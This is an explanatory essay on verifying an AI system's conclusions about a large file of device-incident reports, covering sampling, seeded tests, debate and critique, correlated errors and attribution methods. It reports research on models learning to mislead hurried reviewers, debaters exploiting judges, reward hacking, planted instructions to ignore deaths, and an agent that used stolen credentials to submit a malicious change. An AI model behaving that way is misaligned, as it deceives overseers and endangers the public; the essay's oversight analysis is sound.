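A real case was almost as bad. The law firm Redgrave had 24 people review 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry, using ranking software. According to Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*, the elusion test put recall at 100%, but a random sample of the whole collection put it at 64%. The reviewers had wrongly rejected responsive documents, and the test did not cover the documents they rejected. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute* (2025) reports that in April 2025 a judge in litigation over insulin prices refused to let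 Express Scripts leave documents its reviewers had rejected out of its check.

The regulator's system could misread a report it kept, even though it has no human reviewers who could make this mistake. For example, it might file a report under overheating when the last line mentions a death. Some of the random sample should therefore come from the 100,000 kept reports.

### Reviews by language models in court

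Redgrave also ran a language model over the same documents. The model found 88% of the responsive ones and took 18 hours of one lawyer's time, compared with 1,123 hours for the human team. *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (2026) compared a model's relevance decisions with those of human reviewers and found a recall of 89%.

*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) disputes that the Redgrave result shows the model is better. Redgrave counted everything the model flagged, but for the conventional process it counted only what the human reviewers had also approved. If both need the reviewers' approval, recall is 59.5% for the model and 64% for the older software. If neither does, the figures are 88% and 97%, though using the older software that way would probably cost too much. The sample of 1,000 documents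 also included only 73 responsive ones, so the 95% interval for the model's recall is wide, from 78% to 94%. If a file of a million reports had only twelve relevant ones, a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none of them, and nobody could estimate recall from it.

Those figures also treat one expert's judgement as the truth. Cormack and Grossman report that the human team rejected 34% of the documents that the expert thought responsive. Redgrave later showed the expert the model's reasons in 151 close calls that the expert had marked as not responsive, and the expert changed his mind on ten. Cameron points out that the expert had therefore missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents, unless the model's reasons misled him. By contrast, when Blair and Maron gave their lawyers the same documents twice, the answers were almost identical. A death is easier to recognise than a breach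 of drug-marketing rules, but it may be no easier to judge whether the device caused it. Two people should read any report in the sample that looks borderline, without seeing the system's opinion first.

Judges began to accept reviews by language models only recently. In January 2026, Winston & Strawn wrote in *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) that it could find no authority declaring them reasonable. In June, a California court denied three motions against LinkedIn in a dispute over LinkedIn's use of a model, according to Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026). The court applied the same standards of reasonableness and proportionality as for older software. The sampling and validation around the tool made its use defensible, according to New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026).

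A week later, a judge in *James v. Cerebras* entered an order, agreed to by both sides, on such reviews. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) lists its terms, which include a log of changes to the prompts, 95% confidence for the sample of discarded documents, and an elusion rate of no more than 3%. In the regulator's pile, 3% would be 27,000 reports. A court can tolerate that because it asks whether a search was reasonable for its cost, whereas the regulator needs to know whether anyone died.

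The other side in a lawsuit may also suspect that the sample isn't random. In August 2026 a court approved a way to check this in Disney's case against Midjourney, a company that sells an AI image generator. Twigger gives the details of the order in *Verifiable Sampling for AI Prompts and Outputs*. Software computes a *hash* for each record, a short code that looks random but depends only on the record's contents. The sample is the 385 records with the lowest hashes. Disney's side also gets the full list of hashes, so it can sort the list and confirm that nobody picked the 385 by hand, as ACEDS's *Disney v. Midjourney* explains. It can also use the list to show that a record it knows about is missing. A sample of 385 gives a margin of error of about five percentage points, which is precise enough to estimate how often a common feature appears but far too coarse to find a rare one. The regulator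 could use the same method if the operator holds the only complete copy of the file.

### Reading more where mistakes cost more

A random sample can give some reports a higher chance of selection than others. Staff can divide the pile into groups and read a larger share of the groups where a mistake is more likely or would do more harm. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) used this design to check a language model's assessments of 4,879 documents from which software was meant to remove signs of a person's race. Short documents had a 3.84% chance of selection and long ones a 0.715% chance. To estimate an overall rate, staff have to weight each sampled document by the inverse of its chance of selection, so each short document counts as 26 documents and each long one as 140.

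Suppose that 20,000 of the discarded reports mention intensive care, come from poor scans or have a later entry under the same case number. The regulator could check 750 reports from this risky group and 750 from the remaining 880,000. If all are clean, the limit is 0.4% in each group, or up to 80 missed reports in the risky group and 3,520 in the rest. The total of 3,600 is twice the limit from a plain sample, which is 1,800. But a decisive report now has a 1 in 27 chance of selection if it is in the risky group, and a 1 in 1,173 chance if it is not, compared with 1 in 600 in a plain sample. The value of splitting the sample therefore depends on how well the regulator can guess where the bad reports are.

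Readers can also stop early if the system is bad. If 1% of the discarded reports matter, a reader will find the first one after 100 reports on average, which takes an hour and forty minutes. That report may be enough to refute the verdict, and the reader can then leave the other 1,400 for later. If the system is good, readers can't stop early, because they have to read all 1,500 reports and find none that matter to establish the 0.2% limit.

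If the reports are shuffled once and read in that order, a reader who runs out of time will still have read a random sample. For example, if the decision is moved up and the reader has to stop after 400 clean reports, the limit is 0.75%. But readers who stop because the results look good so far can no longer claim 95% confidence. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require a stopping rule that is fixed before anyone sees the results. They also require a new sample to check the corrected system if the first one exposes a mistake and the operator fixes it.

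No one should overstate what a small sample shows. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a survey of tests for language models, checked a random sample of the papers that an automated screen had excluded. Only one of those sampled belonged in the survey, but the paper still calls the check "not proof of negligible omissions".

### Seeded items

Random sampling is slow for rare events because almost every report it selects is irrelevant. A *seeded item* is a case with a known answer that someone places among the real ones. At airports, threat image projection software inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener raises the alarm. The screener then learns that the picture was a test. Almost no bag contains a real bomb, so supervisors could hardly measure detection using real ones. The pictures also give screeners something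 to find, which is useful because people tend to overlook what they rarely see.

The regulator could take 100 old reports of deaths from similar devices, change the names and dates, and have the operator run them through the same process as the real file, including the scanning. If the system flags all 100, the rule of three puts its miss rate for such reports below 3%. If the system then finds no death report in the real file, a regulator who had thought there was a 50% chance that the file contained one could lower that estimate to about 3%. Checking a random sample of 1,500 reports and finding no deaths would lower it only to 49.96%. Processing the 100 old reports would take minutes.

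All of this depends on real death reports being as easy to recognise as the seeds. The seeds come from deaths that somebody recognised, so they probably leave out the vaguest wording. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari similarly point out that the relevant items a system has found are not a fair sample of all those that exist. They also describe tests on copies of relevant items altered with paraphrases, spelling mistakes or scanning errors. The regulator could rewrite some of the seeds in a manufacturer's mildest language, but the result would hold only for the kinds of change that somebody had thought of. It is also better if the operator doesn't know which reports are seeds, because the operator could give them special treatment.

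The agency can also use seeds to test the human reader. If someone slips ten known reports into the 1,500 and the tired reader catches eight, the agency has a rough idea of how far to trust the reader's other answers.

### Checking someone who has seen all the data

So far the operator's only role has been to hand over reports. Computer scientists have asked whether a person who sees little data can learn more by questioning someone who has seen all of it and may be lying. In an *interactive proof*, a *verifier* with few resources exchanges messages with a powerful *prover*. The verifier must accept a true claim with high probability if the prover is honest, and reject a false one with high probability whatever the prover does.

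Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff (2021), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, studied how to use random samples to check a claim that a given rule fits the data almost as well as any rule of its type. They showed that a verifier can check the claim for one family of rules with far fewer examples than it would take to find a good rule, but that for another family, checking takes about as many examples as learning.

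*Verifying the Unseen* (Herman and Rothblum, 2022) studies claims about how data are distributed, such as how many different values occur or how evenly they are spread. The regulator might want to know whether the complaints come from a few faulty devices or from many. With a million possible serial numbers, a regulator working alone would need on the order of 1,000,000 divided by its logarithm, or some 70,000 random reports. With help from an untrusted operator, the number is on the order of the square root of 1,000,000, or 1,000. Both figures leave out constants, and the second also leaves out logarithmic factors. Checking is easier than estimating because the operator has to commit to specific frequencies, and the regulator only has to test whether a random sample fits them. In a sample of about this size, serial numbers start to repeat often enough to expose a false claim. The protocol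 also keeps the messages short, so the operator need not send the whole list of frequencies.

These guarantees hold only if the verifier draws random items from the real data without the prover's influence and reads each one correctly. Even then, the verifier confirms the claim only approximately, so a small enough falsehood will pass. Herman and Rothblum's general result covers only properties that stay the same when one renames the values, such as the number of different serial numbers. It does not cover a trend over time, because swapping 2024 and 2026 would reverse the trend.

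A simpler exchange would help check whether the failure rate is falling. The operator first hands over the table with the system's reading of every report. The regulator then chooses 300 rows at random and compares them with the original reports. If all 300 match, probably fewer than 1% of the rows in the table are wrong, and an ordinary program can recompute the trend from it. But 1% of a million rows is 10,000. If the latest year had 100,000 reports and all the wrong rows were from that year, they could hide a tenth of its reports. The regulator should therefore take more of the sample from recent months.

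No such exchange can shorten the search for deaths in the same way. A dishonest operator can send the same messages an honest one would send if the file contained no deaths, so the regulator can tell the two apart only by opening one of the missing reports.

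## The case for having other AI systems check

A random sample will almost certainly miss a single report of a death. People can't read the whole pile by evening, but another AI system could if the operator ran many copies of it at once. Some researchers therefore want a second system to search for errors and a person to judge only the points where the two systems disagree. These researchers work in *scalable oversight*, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do or work too fast for them to follow.

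Asking the original system to check itself would leave its blind spots in place, but a different system may not share them.

### From a million reports to one

The simplest version of this check is *critique*. One system defends the verdict and another, the critic, tries to refute it. For the claim that no report shows a death, a critique has three steps:

1. The operator gives the critic the claim and all one million reports, including the original scans, but not the defender's notes.
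2. The critic looks for a report that contradicts the claim, and returns its number and the sentence that matters.
3. The reviewer opens that report in the agency's own database and reads it.

Suppose the critic returns report 614,207, in which a nurse wrote that the team "could not revive" the patient. The regulator can now check an existence claim, that this report shows a death, instead of an absence claim that would take thousands of hours to confirm. A reviewer can probably settle it in a minute, without needing to trust the critic or know how it searched.

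In a *debate*, the defender can answer the critic. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers while a less capable judge decides which is right. In this example, the defender might reply that the patient died of pneumonia after staff had disconnected the device. The critic might then produce a follow-up entry, filed two weeks later, recording that the battery failed while the patient was still connected. The reviewer then needs to read only three short passages to answer a single question.

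Debate relies on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. That is plausible if the file contains a death, because the critic can quote the report. It's less clear if the file contains none, because an honest defender then has no report to point to, while the critic can keep producing reports that seem to describe deaths. If the critic wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the set-aside reports, the reviewer would have 900 to read, which would take 15 hours. The reviewer should therefore ask for only the critic's ten best reports.

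If the critic also finds nothing, the regulator still has only a claim that something is absent from the data. How much the second search adds depends on how often the two systems miss the same reports.

Debate can also narrow a dispute over a count to a single report that a person can read. Suppose the defender counts 5,000 device failures in a file of about a million reports, and the critic counts 7,000. Each system must give separate counts for the two halves of the file. Since each system's two counts must add up to its total, the systems disagree about at least one half, which they split again. After 20 splits they reach a single report, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The method is related to interactive proofs.

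Both systems will have misread some reports, though, and one misread report hardly affects a trend. The regulator would learn more by stopping the splitting while many reports are still in dispute. If the critic lists 2,000 failures that the defender didn't count, the reviewer can read a random 30 of them in half an hour. If the critic is right, nearly all 30 will describe a failure.

### Early experiments with judges who could not read the text

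Researchers first tested debate mainly on reading comprehension. A judge who has not read a long story is in roughly the same position as a regulator who has not read the file. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can tell whether the judge reached it.

The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) showed readers one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments didn't make readers more accurate, but excerpts that a person had picked from the text did. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they hired professional writers to add counter-arguments. The 16 judges had five minutes for each judgement and could look at the story in that time. They did slightly worse with the arguments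 than without, though the difference was not statistically significant.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the debaters could read the story but the judges could not. Most of the debaters were students from New York University's debate team. In each turn they could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations verified by the software. Judges had no time limit, but they lost points for every extra round. The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

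*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI models as debaters. Software again checked the quotations, and each debate had a limit of 900 words, which takes about four minutes to read. The human judges seem to have taken longer, since they spent more than a thousand hours on 6,476 judgements, or over nine minutes each on average.

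| Experiment | Judges | No arguments | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds, human writers | People with five minutes and access to the story | 75% | not tested | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People who saw only quotations | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 as debater | People who saw only quotations | not tested | 80% | 78% |
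| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | People who saw only quotations | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | AI models that saw only quotations | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate seems to have helped when the judges couldn't read the text themselves and the debaters were good at finding evidence. GPT-4 wasn't good at finding evidence, and when it debated itself, 35% of the material it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for the human debaters. The human debates were also efficient, with judges seeing an average of only 3.5% of the story.

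A lone adviser is most dangerous when it is good at arguing. Dishonest human advisers working alone deceived their judges 40% of the time. When Khan and colleagues selected for more persuasive answers, judges became less accurate with a single adviser and more accurate with two debaters. This is the best evidence from these years for giving the regulator a second AI system that argues against the first one's conclusion.

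The human debates produced only a small sample of mistakes, about two dozen. In 46% of them, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. In 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. A regulator should therefore let the defender reply at least once before deciding. Extra rounds may not help much, because AI judges in another experiment did no better with three rounds than with one.

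*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports that experiment, which used only AI judges but covered nine sets of questions, including mathematics, science and images. Debate beat consultancy throughout. On questions about a hidden article, debate also beat answering without the article, except when the judge was the weakest model. But every judge did best when it read the article itself. A regulator who can open the disputed report should therefore read all of it rather than decide from the quotations. On questions with no hidden text, debate gave the judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

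Kenton and colleagues also let the stronger model choose which answer to defend, as the regulator's system does. When it chose wrongly and faced no opponent, the judges mostly accepted its answer. With an opponent, they noticed the error much more often, but they also rejected more correct answers. On the questions about hidden articles, the model chose correctly 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate overall without the opponent. An opponent is probably still worthwhile for the regulator, because doubting a correct verdict may add an hour of reading, while accepting a wrong one could leave a lethal device on sale.

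All of these experiments used far less text than the regulator has. The stories in Khan and colleagues' study had a median length of about 7,000 tokens, and the regulator's file is some 40,000 times longer. They call it an open question whether debate works with much larger bodies of evidence. They also limit their result to debates in which the judge can verify quotations, since a debater could otherwise invent a story that fits the wrong answer. The regulator can at least meet that condition by looking up the report number.

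### Results from 2025 and 2026

The judges in Michael and colleagues' study started with no opinion because they knew nothing about the story, but a regulator who approved the device last year may well have one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) pointed out that researchers in this field had paid little attention to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on ten obscure scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. They recruited people so that about half began with a false belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41% to 58% among those who read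 a debate, and went from 51% to 49% among those who questioned a single adviser.

That is a real improvement, but still far below Khan and colleagues' 88%. The two experiments differ in many ways, so the exact reason is unknown. One likely reason is that these debaters had no hidden text to quote from, so the judges heard two confident accounts and had little to check them against. The judges' own confidence was only a slight guide to whether they were right. Among those who were at least 85% sure after the debate, three quarters were right.

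Using several judges helped more. Combining individual judgements by vote, with more weight given to confident people, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Letting people discuss the debate before their final answer did not raise accuracy further. If three inspectors are available, they should read the dispute separately and vote.

The results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which was not quite statistically significant, and Gemma 3's, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is a promising aid for people but a doubtful one for weaker AI supervisors. Their figures also suggest that a model's own knowledge can matter more than the debate. When the researchers hadn't given them a false belief, the five commercial models were right between 79% and 96% of the time after the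 debate, compared with 58% for people, though the comparison is unfair to the people, whom the researchers had chosen partly for being wrong.

According to Carro and colleagues, Elasky and colleagues (2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The regulator's debaters should meet this condition because they have processed the file. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study of four oversight games, in which debate succeeded more often than the other methods at a given difference in ability between the supervisor and the supervised system. But every method, including debate, succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

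### Training models to convince a reviewer in a hurry

A critic that writes a short, persuasive objection may have learned to persuade without learning to be right. Companies commonly train models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they rate highly. If the raters can't tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct, the model gets the same reward for both.

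In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training models with human feedback affected reviewers who had three to ten minutes to judge an answer. The researchers hadn't told the models to mislead anyone, but after the training the models were better at convincing reviewers and no better at the tasks. The rate at which reviewers accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems.

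This is a problem for the regulator, who has about as much time for each disputed report as those reviewers had for each answer. It's also a reason to prefer a critic that returns a report number over one that writes a long argument, because training can make an argument more convincing but can't change what the hospital wrote in the report.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried to train models to write answers that are easy to check, in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They gave a strong model school mathematics problems and rewarded it for correct solutions that a smaller model accepted. They also trained a "sneaky" version to write wrong solutions that the smaller model would accept, and used these to make the smaller model harder to fool. As training went on, people working under time pressure became more accurate at checking the helpful version's solutions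 but less accurate at checking the sneaky version's, so a model can use the same skill to make a wrong answer convincing. A step in a school mathematics problem is also much easier to verify than a claim about a million reports.

Later researchers have used debate itself in training. Carro and colleagues describe two such experiments from 2026. Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker AI judge, which improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues found that training with debate led to less *reward hacking* (getting a high score without doing what the developers wanted) than ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings. So an opponent seems to reduce what a model gains from misleading answers, but not to eliminate it.

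### When two systems miss the same report

Suppose the defender and the critic each miss 10% of reports that describe a death. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss such a report is 10% × 10%, or 1%. But if the critic misses 60% of the reports that the defender misses, the chance is 10% × 60%, or 6%, even though each system still misses only 10% on its own.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that the file contains one report of a death. Leaving false alarms aside, that chance falls to about 9% if the defender finds nothing. If the critic also finds nothing, it falls to 1% if their errors are independent, but only to 5.7% if their errors are correlated.

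The general formula is short. If each system misses a share *m* of the cases and the correlation between their misses is *r*, then

share missed by both = m² + r × m(1 − m)

With *m* at 10%, a joint miss rate of 6% corresponds to a correlation of 0.56. A correlation of 0.2 would give 2.8%.

Measured correlations between models can be higher than that, at least in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training left it almost unchanged. The typical correlation among people in a crowd is 0.1 to 0.3. If *k* equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation *r*, averaging their forecasts multiplies the typical error by √((1 + (k − 1)r)/k). Averaging three independent forecasts would therefore cut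 the error by 42%, compared with 32% for three people with a correlation of 0.2 and 8% for three models with a correlation of 0.77.

Better models may also make more similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models are more alike than their accuracy would explain, and that this similarity rises strongly with capability. Harder questions accounted for little of the rise, and choosing models with a different internal design may not be enough to avoid it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong, and found higher correlation among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

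These figures can't simply replace the 60% in the example, because choosing the same wrong answer is different from overlooking the same report, and forecasting errors often come from surprises nobody could have foreseen. Still, the figures make it unwise to assume that the systems' errors are independent. Using a critic from another developer is sensible, but it won't help if both systems receive the same faulty text, so the critic should get the original scans and extract the text itself.

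The regulator can measure how much the two systems' misses overlap by seeding death reports and checking which ones both systems miss. This takes many seeded reports, because only those the defender misses show how the critic performs on the defender's failures. If the defender misses ten out of 100 and the critic misses six of those ten, the 95% confidence interval for the critic's miss rate on such cases runs from about 26% to 88%.

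How the systems combine their answers also matters. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate. In panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 17% of the time and adopted one 9% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11% and 28%. Forcing panels of three copies to agree lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. For the claim about deaths, the systems shouldn't vote or seek agreement. If one returns a report number, a person should read the report, even if six others see no problem.

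### How METR read 70,000 messages

In the summer of 2026, three investigators had to rely on this kind of help during six days at OpenAI. Two were from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), drew on more than 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents had posted to one another, and on about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of individual agents' work. Reading the messages and files alone, at one a minute, would have taken almost 1,200 hours, and three people working eight-hour days would have had 144 hours in total.

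The investigators delegated much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents", using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. A single pass over the regulator's file would cost roughly $2,400, less than 1/160 of that amount. The investigators used an automated classifier to sort the messages into categories, then counted how many of each kind the agents sent per hour. When the classifier was especially bad at telling two categories apart, they merged the two, which made the chart coarser but more reliable. For one question, they drew a random sample of 30 agents' runs.

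Most of the analysis used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the events under investigation. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under a harmless description. The analysis agent that summarised the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive, and the investigators judged the summary substantially misleading. When they had another analysis agent review the behaviour, it said the first may have overstated how concerning the behaviour was. The investigators found no specific evidence that either agent had deliberately played the behaviour down. Still, a reader who relied on the second review would have been further from the truth than one who read only the first summary.

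## The case for examining what the model relied on

A second AI system gives the reviewer another conclusion whose basis they can't see. Researchers in *interpretability*, the study of how models arrive at their outputs, would rather examine what the first system based its conclusion on. If the conclusion depended on only forty of the million reports, a person could review those forty. Researchers can also look for signs of what produced the conclusion in the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while it processes text.

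Asking a model for citations is not enough to show what it relied on, because a citation is just more text the model has generated. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *corroborative* sources, which support a statement, from *contributive* ones, which caused the model to make it. Suppose the model misreads "no sign of overheating" in a report and says that the device overheated. A search for corroborative sources finds nothing, but a search for contributive ones leads to the misread report, where a person can see the mistake.

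### Deleting reports and running the model again

*Context attribution* estimates which parts of the supplied text changed a model's answer. The method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues has three steps:

1. Split the text into sources, such as sentences or whole reports. Delete about half of them at random and compute how probable the model's original answer is, given what remains. Repeat with other random deletions.
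2. Fit a simple formula that predicts this probability from the list of sources present.
3. Take each source's weight in the formula as its score.

If *p* is the probability of the original answer, and each *x* is 1 for a source that stays in and 0 for one that is missing, the formula is

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

The left side is the *log-odds* of the answer because log-odds, like a sum, can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, which suits texts in which only a few sources matter.

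Take four reports and the statement "the device overheats while charging". Report A describes a battery too hot to touch, and report B gives a high temperature reading from another hospital. Report C is about a cracked screen and report D about a late delivery. Six runs might give these results:

| Reports left in | Probability of the statement | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 95% | 3 |
| B, C, D | 50% | 0 |
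| A, C, D | 73% | 1 |
| C, D | 12% | −2 |
| A, B | 95% | 3 |
| A, D | 73% | 1 |

Deleting A lowers the log-odds by 3, deleting B lowers them by 2, and deleting C or D makes no difference. The scores are therefore 3, 2, 0 and 0, and the reviewer should read A first. Without any evidence, the statement still has a probability of 12%, perhaps because the training data included many stories about hot batteries.

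Longer texts need few runs; in one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 32 were enough for a text of 98 sentences. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sources that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sources. The scores also predict the effect of further deletions well. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compared predicted with actual effects for three open models on three sets of texts and found rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect.

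Attribution can also catch sabotage. Someone could hide text in an incident report telling the model to ignore deaths, and a regulator who read only the twelve cited reports would never see it. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions of this kind, the planted text received the highest attribution score in 85% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the attack.

With 32 runs, reading the regulator's file would cost about $77,000 instead of $2,400, though all the runs could happen at the same time. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes cheaper approximations, including using a smaller model as a stand-in, but smaller stand-ins gave less faithful scores. Another shortcut is to look at a model's *attention weights*, which control how much each word draws on the others. Averaging these weights worked almost as well as deletion for one small model and poorly for another. *Learning to Attribute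 with Attention* (2025) shows that some parts of a model have high attention weights on text that seems unrelated to the answer, and proposes learning how much each part should count.

A more basic problem than cost for the regulator is that attribution works only on text that a model takes in at once. If the system read the file in pieces and wrote its verdict from notes, attribution can identify only which notes mattered, and it gives no score to a report that the notes left out.

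### When deletion gives the wrong answer

Copies are one source of error. If report B were a copy of report A, deleting just one would change nothing, so a test that deleted one report at a time would give both a score of zero. Random deletions sometimes remove both, so they can detect the reports' effect, but the formula no longer fits. Fitted to every combination of A and B, it would predict a probability of 32% with both missing, but the true figure is 12%.

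The twelve overheating reports are all different, but any one of them is enough to show that the device can overheat. Deleting a random half of the file removes all twelve only about once in 4,096 runs. The chance of that happening in 32 runs is below 1%, so all twelve would probably get scores near zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest setting aside a few runs to test the formula, but those runs would almost certainly show no change either, so the formula would pass. The regulator should instead delete all twelve together.

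If the model already learned in training that this device overheats, the reports will also get low scores, even though they support the answer. Trinh and colleagues tested this by training three open models further on one body of text about cybersecurity. They then asked the models questions with six passages attached, three from that text and three from text the models had not seen, and checked whether four attribution methods could tell the two kinds apart. The best method had a precision of 0.52, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The further training stood in for ordinary training, whose contents the researchers could not control, but the result is still a good reason not to discard a report because of a low score.

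Deletion also shortens the input, which can itself change the answer. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) masked all the irrelevant text so that two open models could attend only to the evidence and the question. With 30,000 masked tokens in between, performance still fell by at least 7.9%. According to *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026), deleting text usually removes both evidence and distraction, which have opposite effects. On four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, crude deletion and deletion of only irrelevant text sometimes led to opposite conclusions about whether less text helps. A reviewer who deletes twelve reports should therefore also try deleting twelve unrelated ones of the same length.

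Deleting reports doesn't help check the claim that no report shows a death. No report produced that claim, so removing any of them leaves it unchanged, and a death report that the system overlooked will score zero like the rest. The finding that the failure rate is falling depends slightly on nearly every report, so there is no short list to read. The regulator can still delete reports in groups, such as all those from one hospital or all those on the manufacturer's new form. If the decline disappears without the new forms, someone should read a few dozen of them. When the system has produced a table with one row per report, an ordinary program can delete the groups and recalculate the rate in seconds, without running the model again.

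### Checks that take minutes

A reviewer can run rough versions of these tests by typing questions. To test the overheating claim, the regulator could put the twelve reports and 300 others into one window, ask whether the device overheats, then delete the twelve and ask again. At about 94,000 tokens, each question would cost less than a dollar. If the answer changes, it depended on the twelve; otherwise, the model is using other reports or its training. Neither result shows that the twelve reports are true.

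Editing a report can be more revealing than deleting it, because the length stays about the same. If the regulator changes "too hot to touch" to "cool to the touch" in every relevant report and the system still reports overheating, its answer doesn't come from those words. To check a trend, the regulator could swap the dates of the earliest and latest reports in a sample, which should turn a decline into a rise.

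Reversing the question tests whether the wording produced the answer. The regulator, who asked whether the failure rate was falling, can ask in a new session whether it is rising. If the system answers yes to both, the wording determined its answers. Consistent answers are only weak evidence that the conclusion is right, because the system may have misread the manufacturer's new form both times.

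The easiest check is to repeat the run. If the system reports twelve cases of overheating, then nine, then fifteen, the regulator knows not to rely on the count. Agreement between runs is less informative, because a system that gives a different answer in 20% of runs will still give its usual answer five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). It takes 14 identical runs to bring that chance below 5%. Repetition also can't expose an error that occurs every time, such as leaving out three months of scans that have no readable text. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) tested detectors that compare repeated answers, and on one of its four benchmarks they did about as well as chance.

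### Tracing an answer to the training data

If an answer stays the same after the relevant reports are removed, the reviewer may want to know where in the training data it came from. *Training-data attribution* is the attempt to find out. The ideal test would be to remove one training example, train the model again and compare the answers, but doing this for billions of examples is impractical.

*Influence functions*, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result without retraining. Let *L(q)* be the model's error on the answer in question, *L(z)* its error on a training example *z*, and *n* the number of training examples. Removing *z* changes the error on the answer by roughly

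(1 ÷ n) × ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The last term describes how example *z* changed the model's internal settings during training, and the first gradient measures how sensitive the answer is to such a change. The matrix *H* accounts for the effect of all the other examples. For a model with eight billion settings, *H* has 64 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

These estimates may not identify real causes. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that in language models, the estimates can be only weakly related to what happens when researchers remove training examples or change their weight. *Under the Influence* (2026) warns that an example may get a high score because it shares some other feature with the question. For instance, a story about a different device might score highly because it is formatted like an incident report. *On Representational and Functional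 Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) also warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make, such as that a model never learned from a certain publisher.

A simpler approach is to search the training data for wording from the model's answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the fully open OLMo models, searching 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) in about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length.

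The search is fast because the researchers sorted the training data in advance. They treated every position in the text as the start of a passage and put the passages in alphabetical order. A search that repeatedly halves this list of 4.6 trillion entries takes only about 42 steps. The tool finds the longest match starting at each word of the answer, drops matches that lie inside longer ones, and keeps those made up of the rarest words. For an answer of 458 tokens, it keeps 23 matches. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by relevance to the whole conversation.

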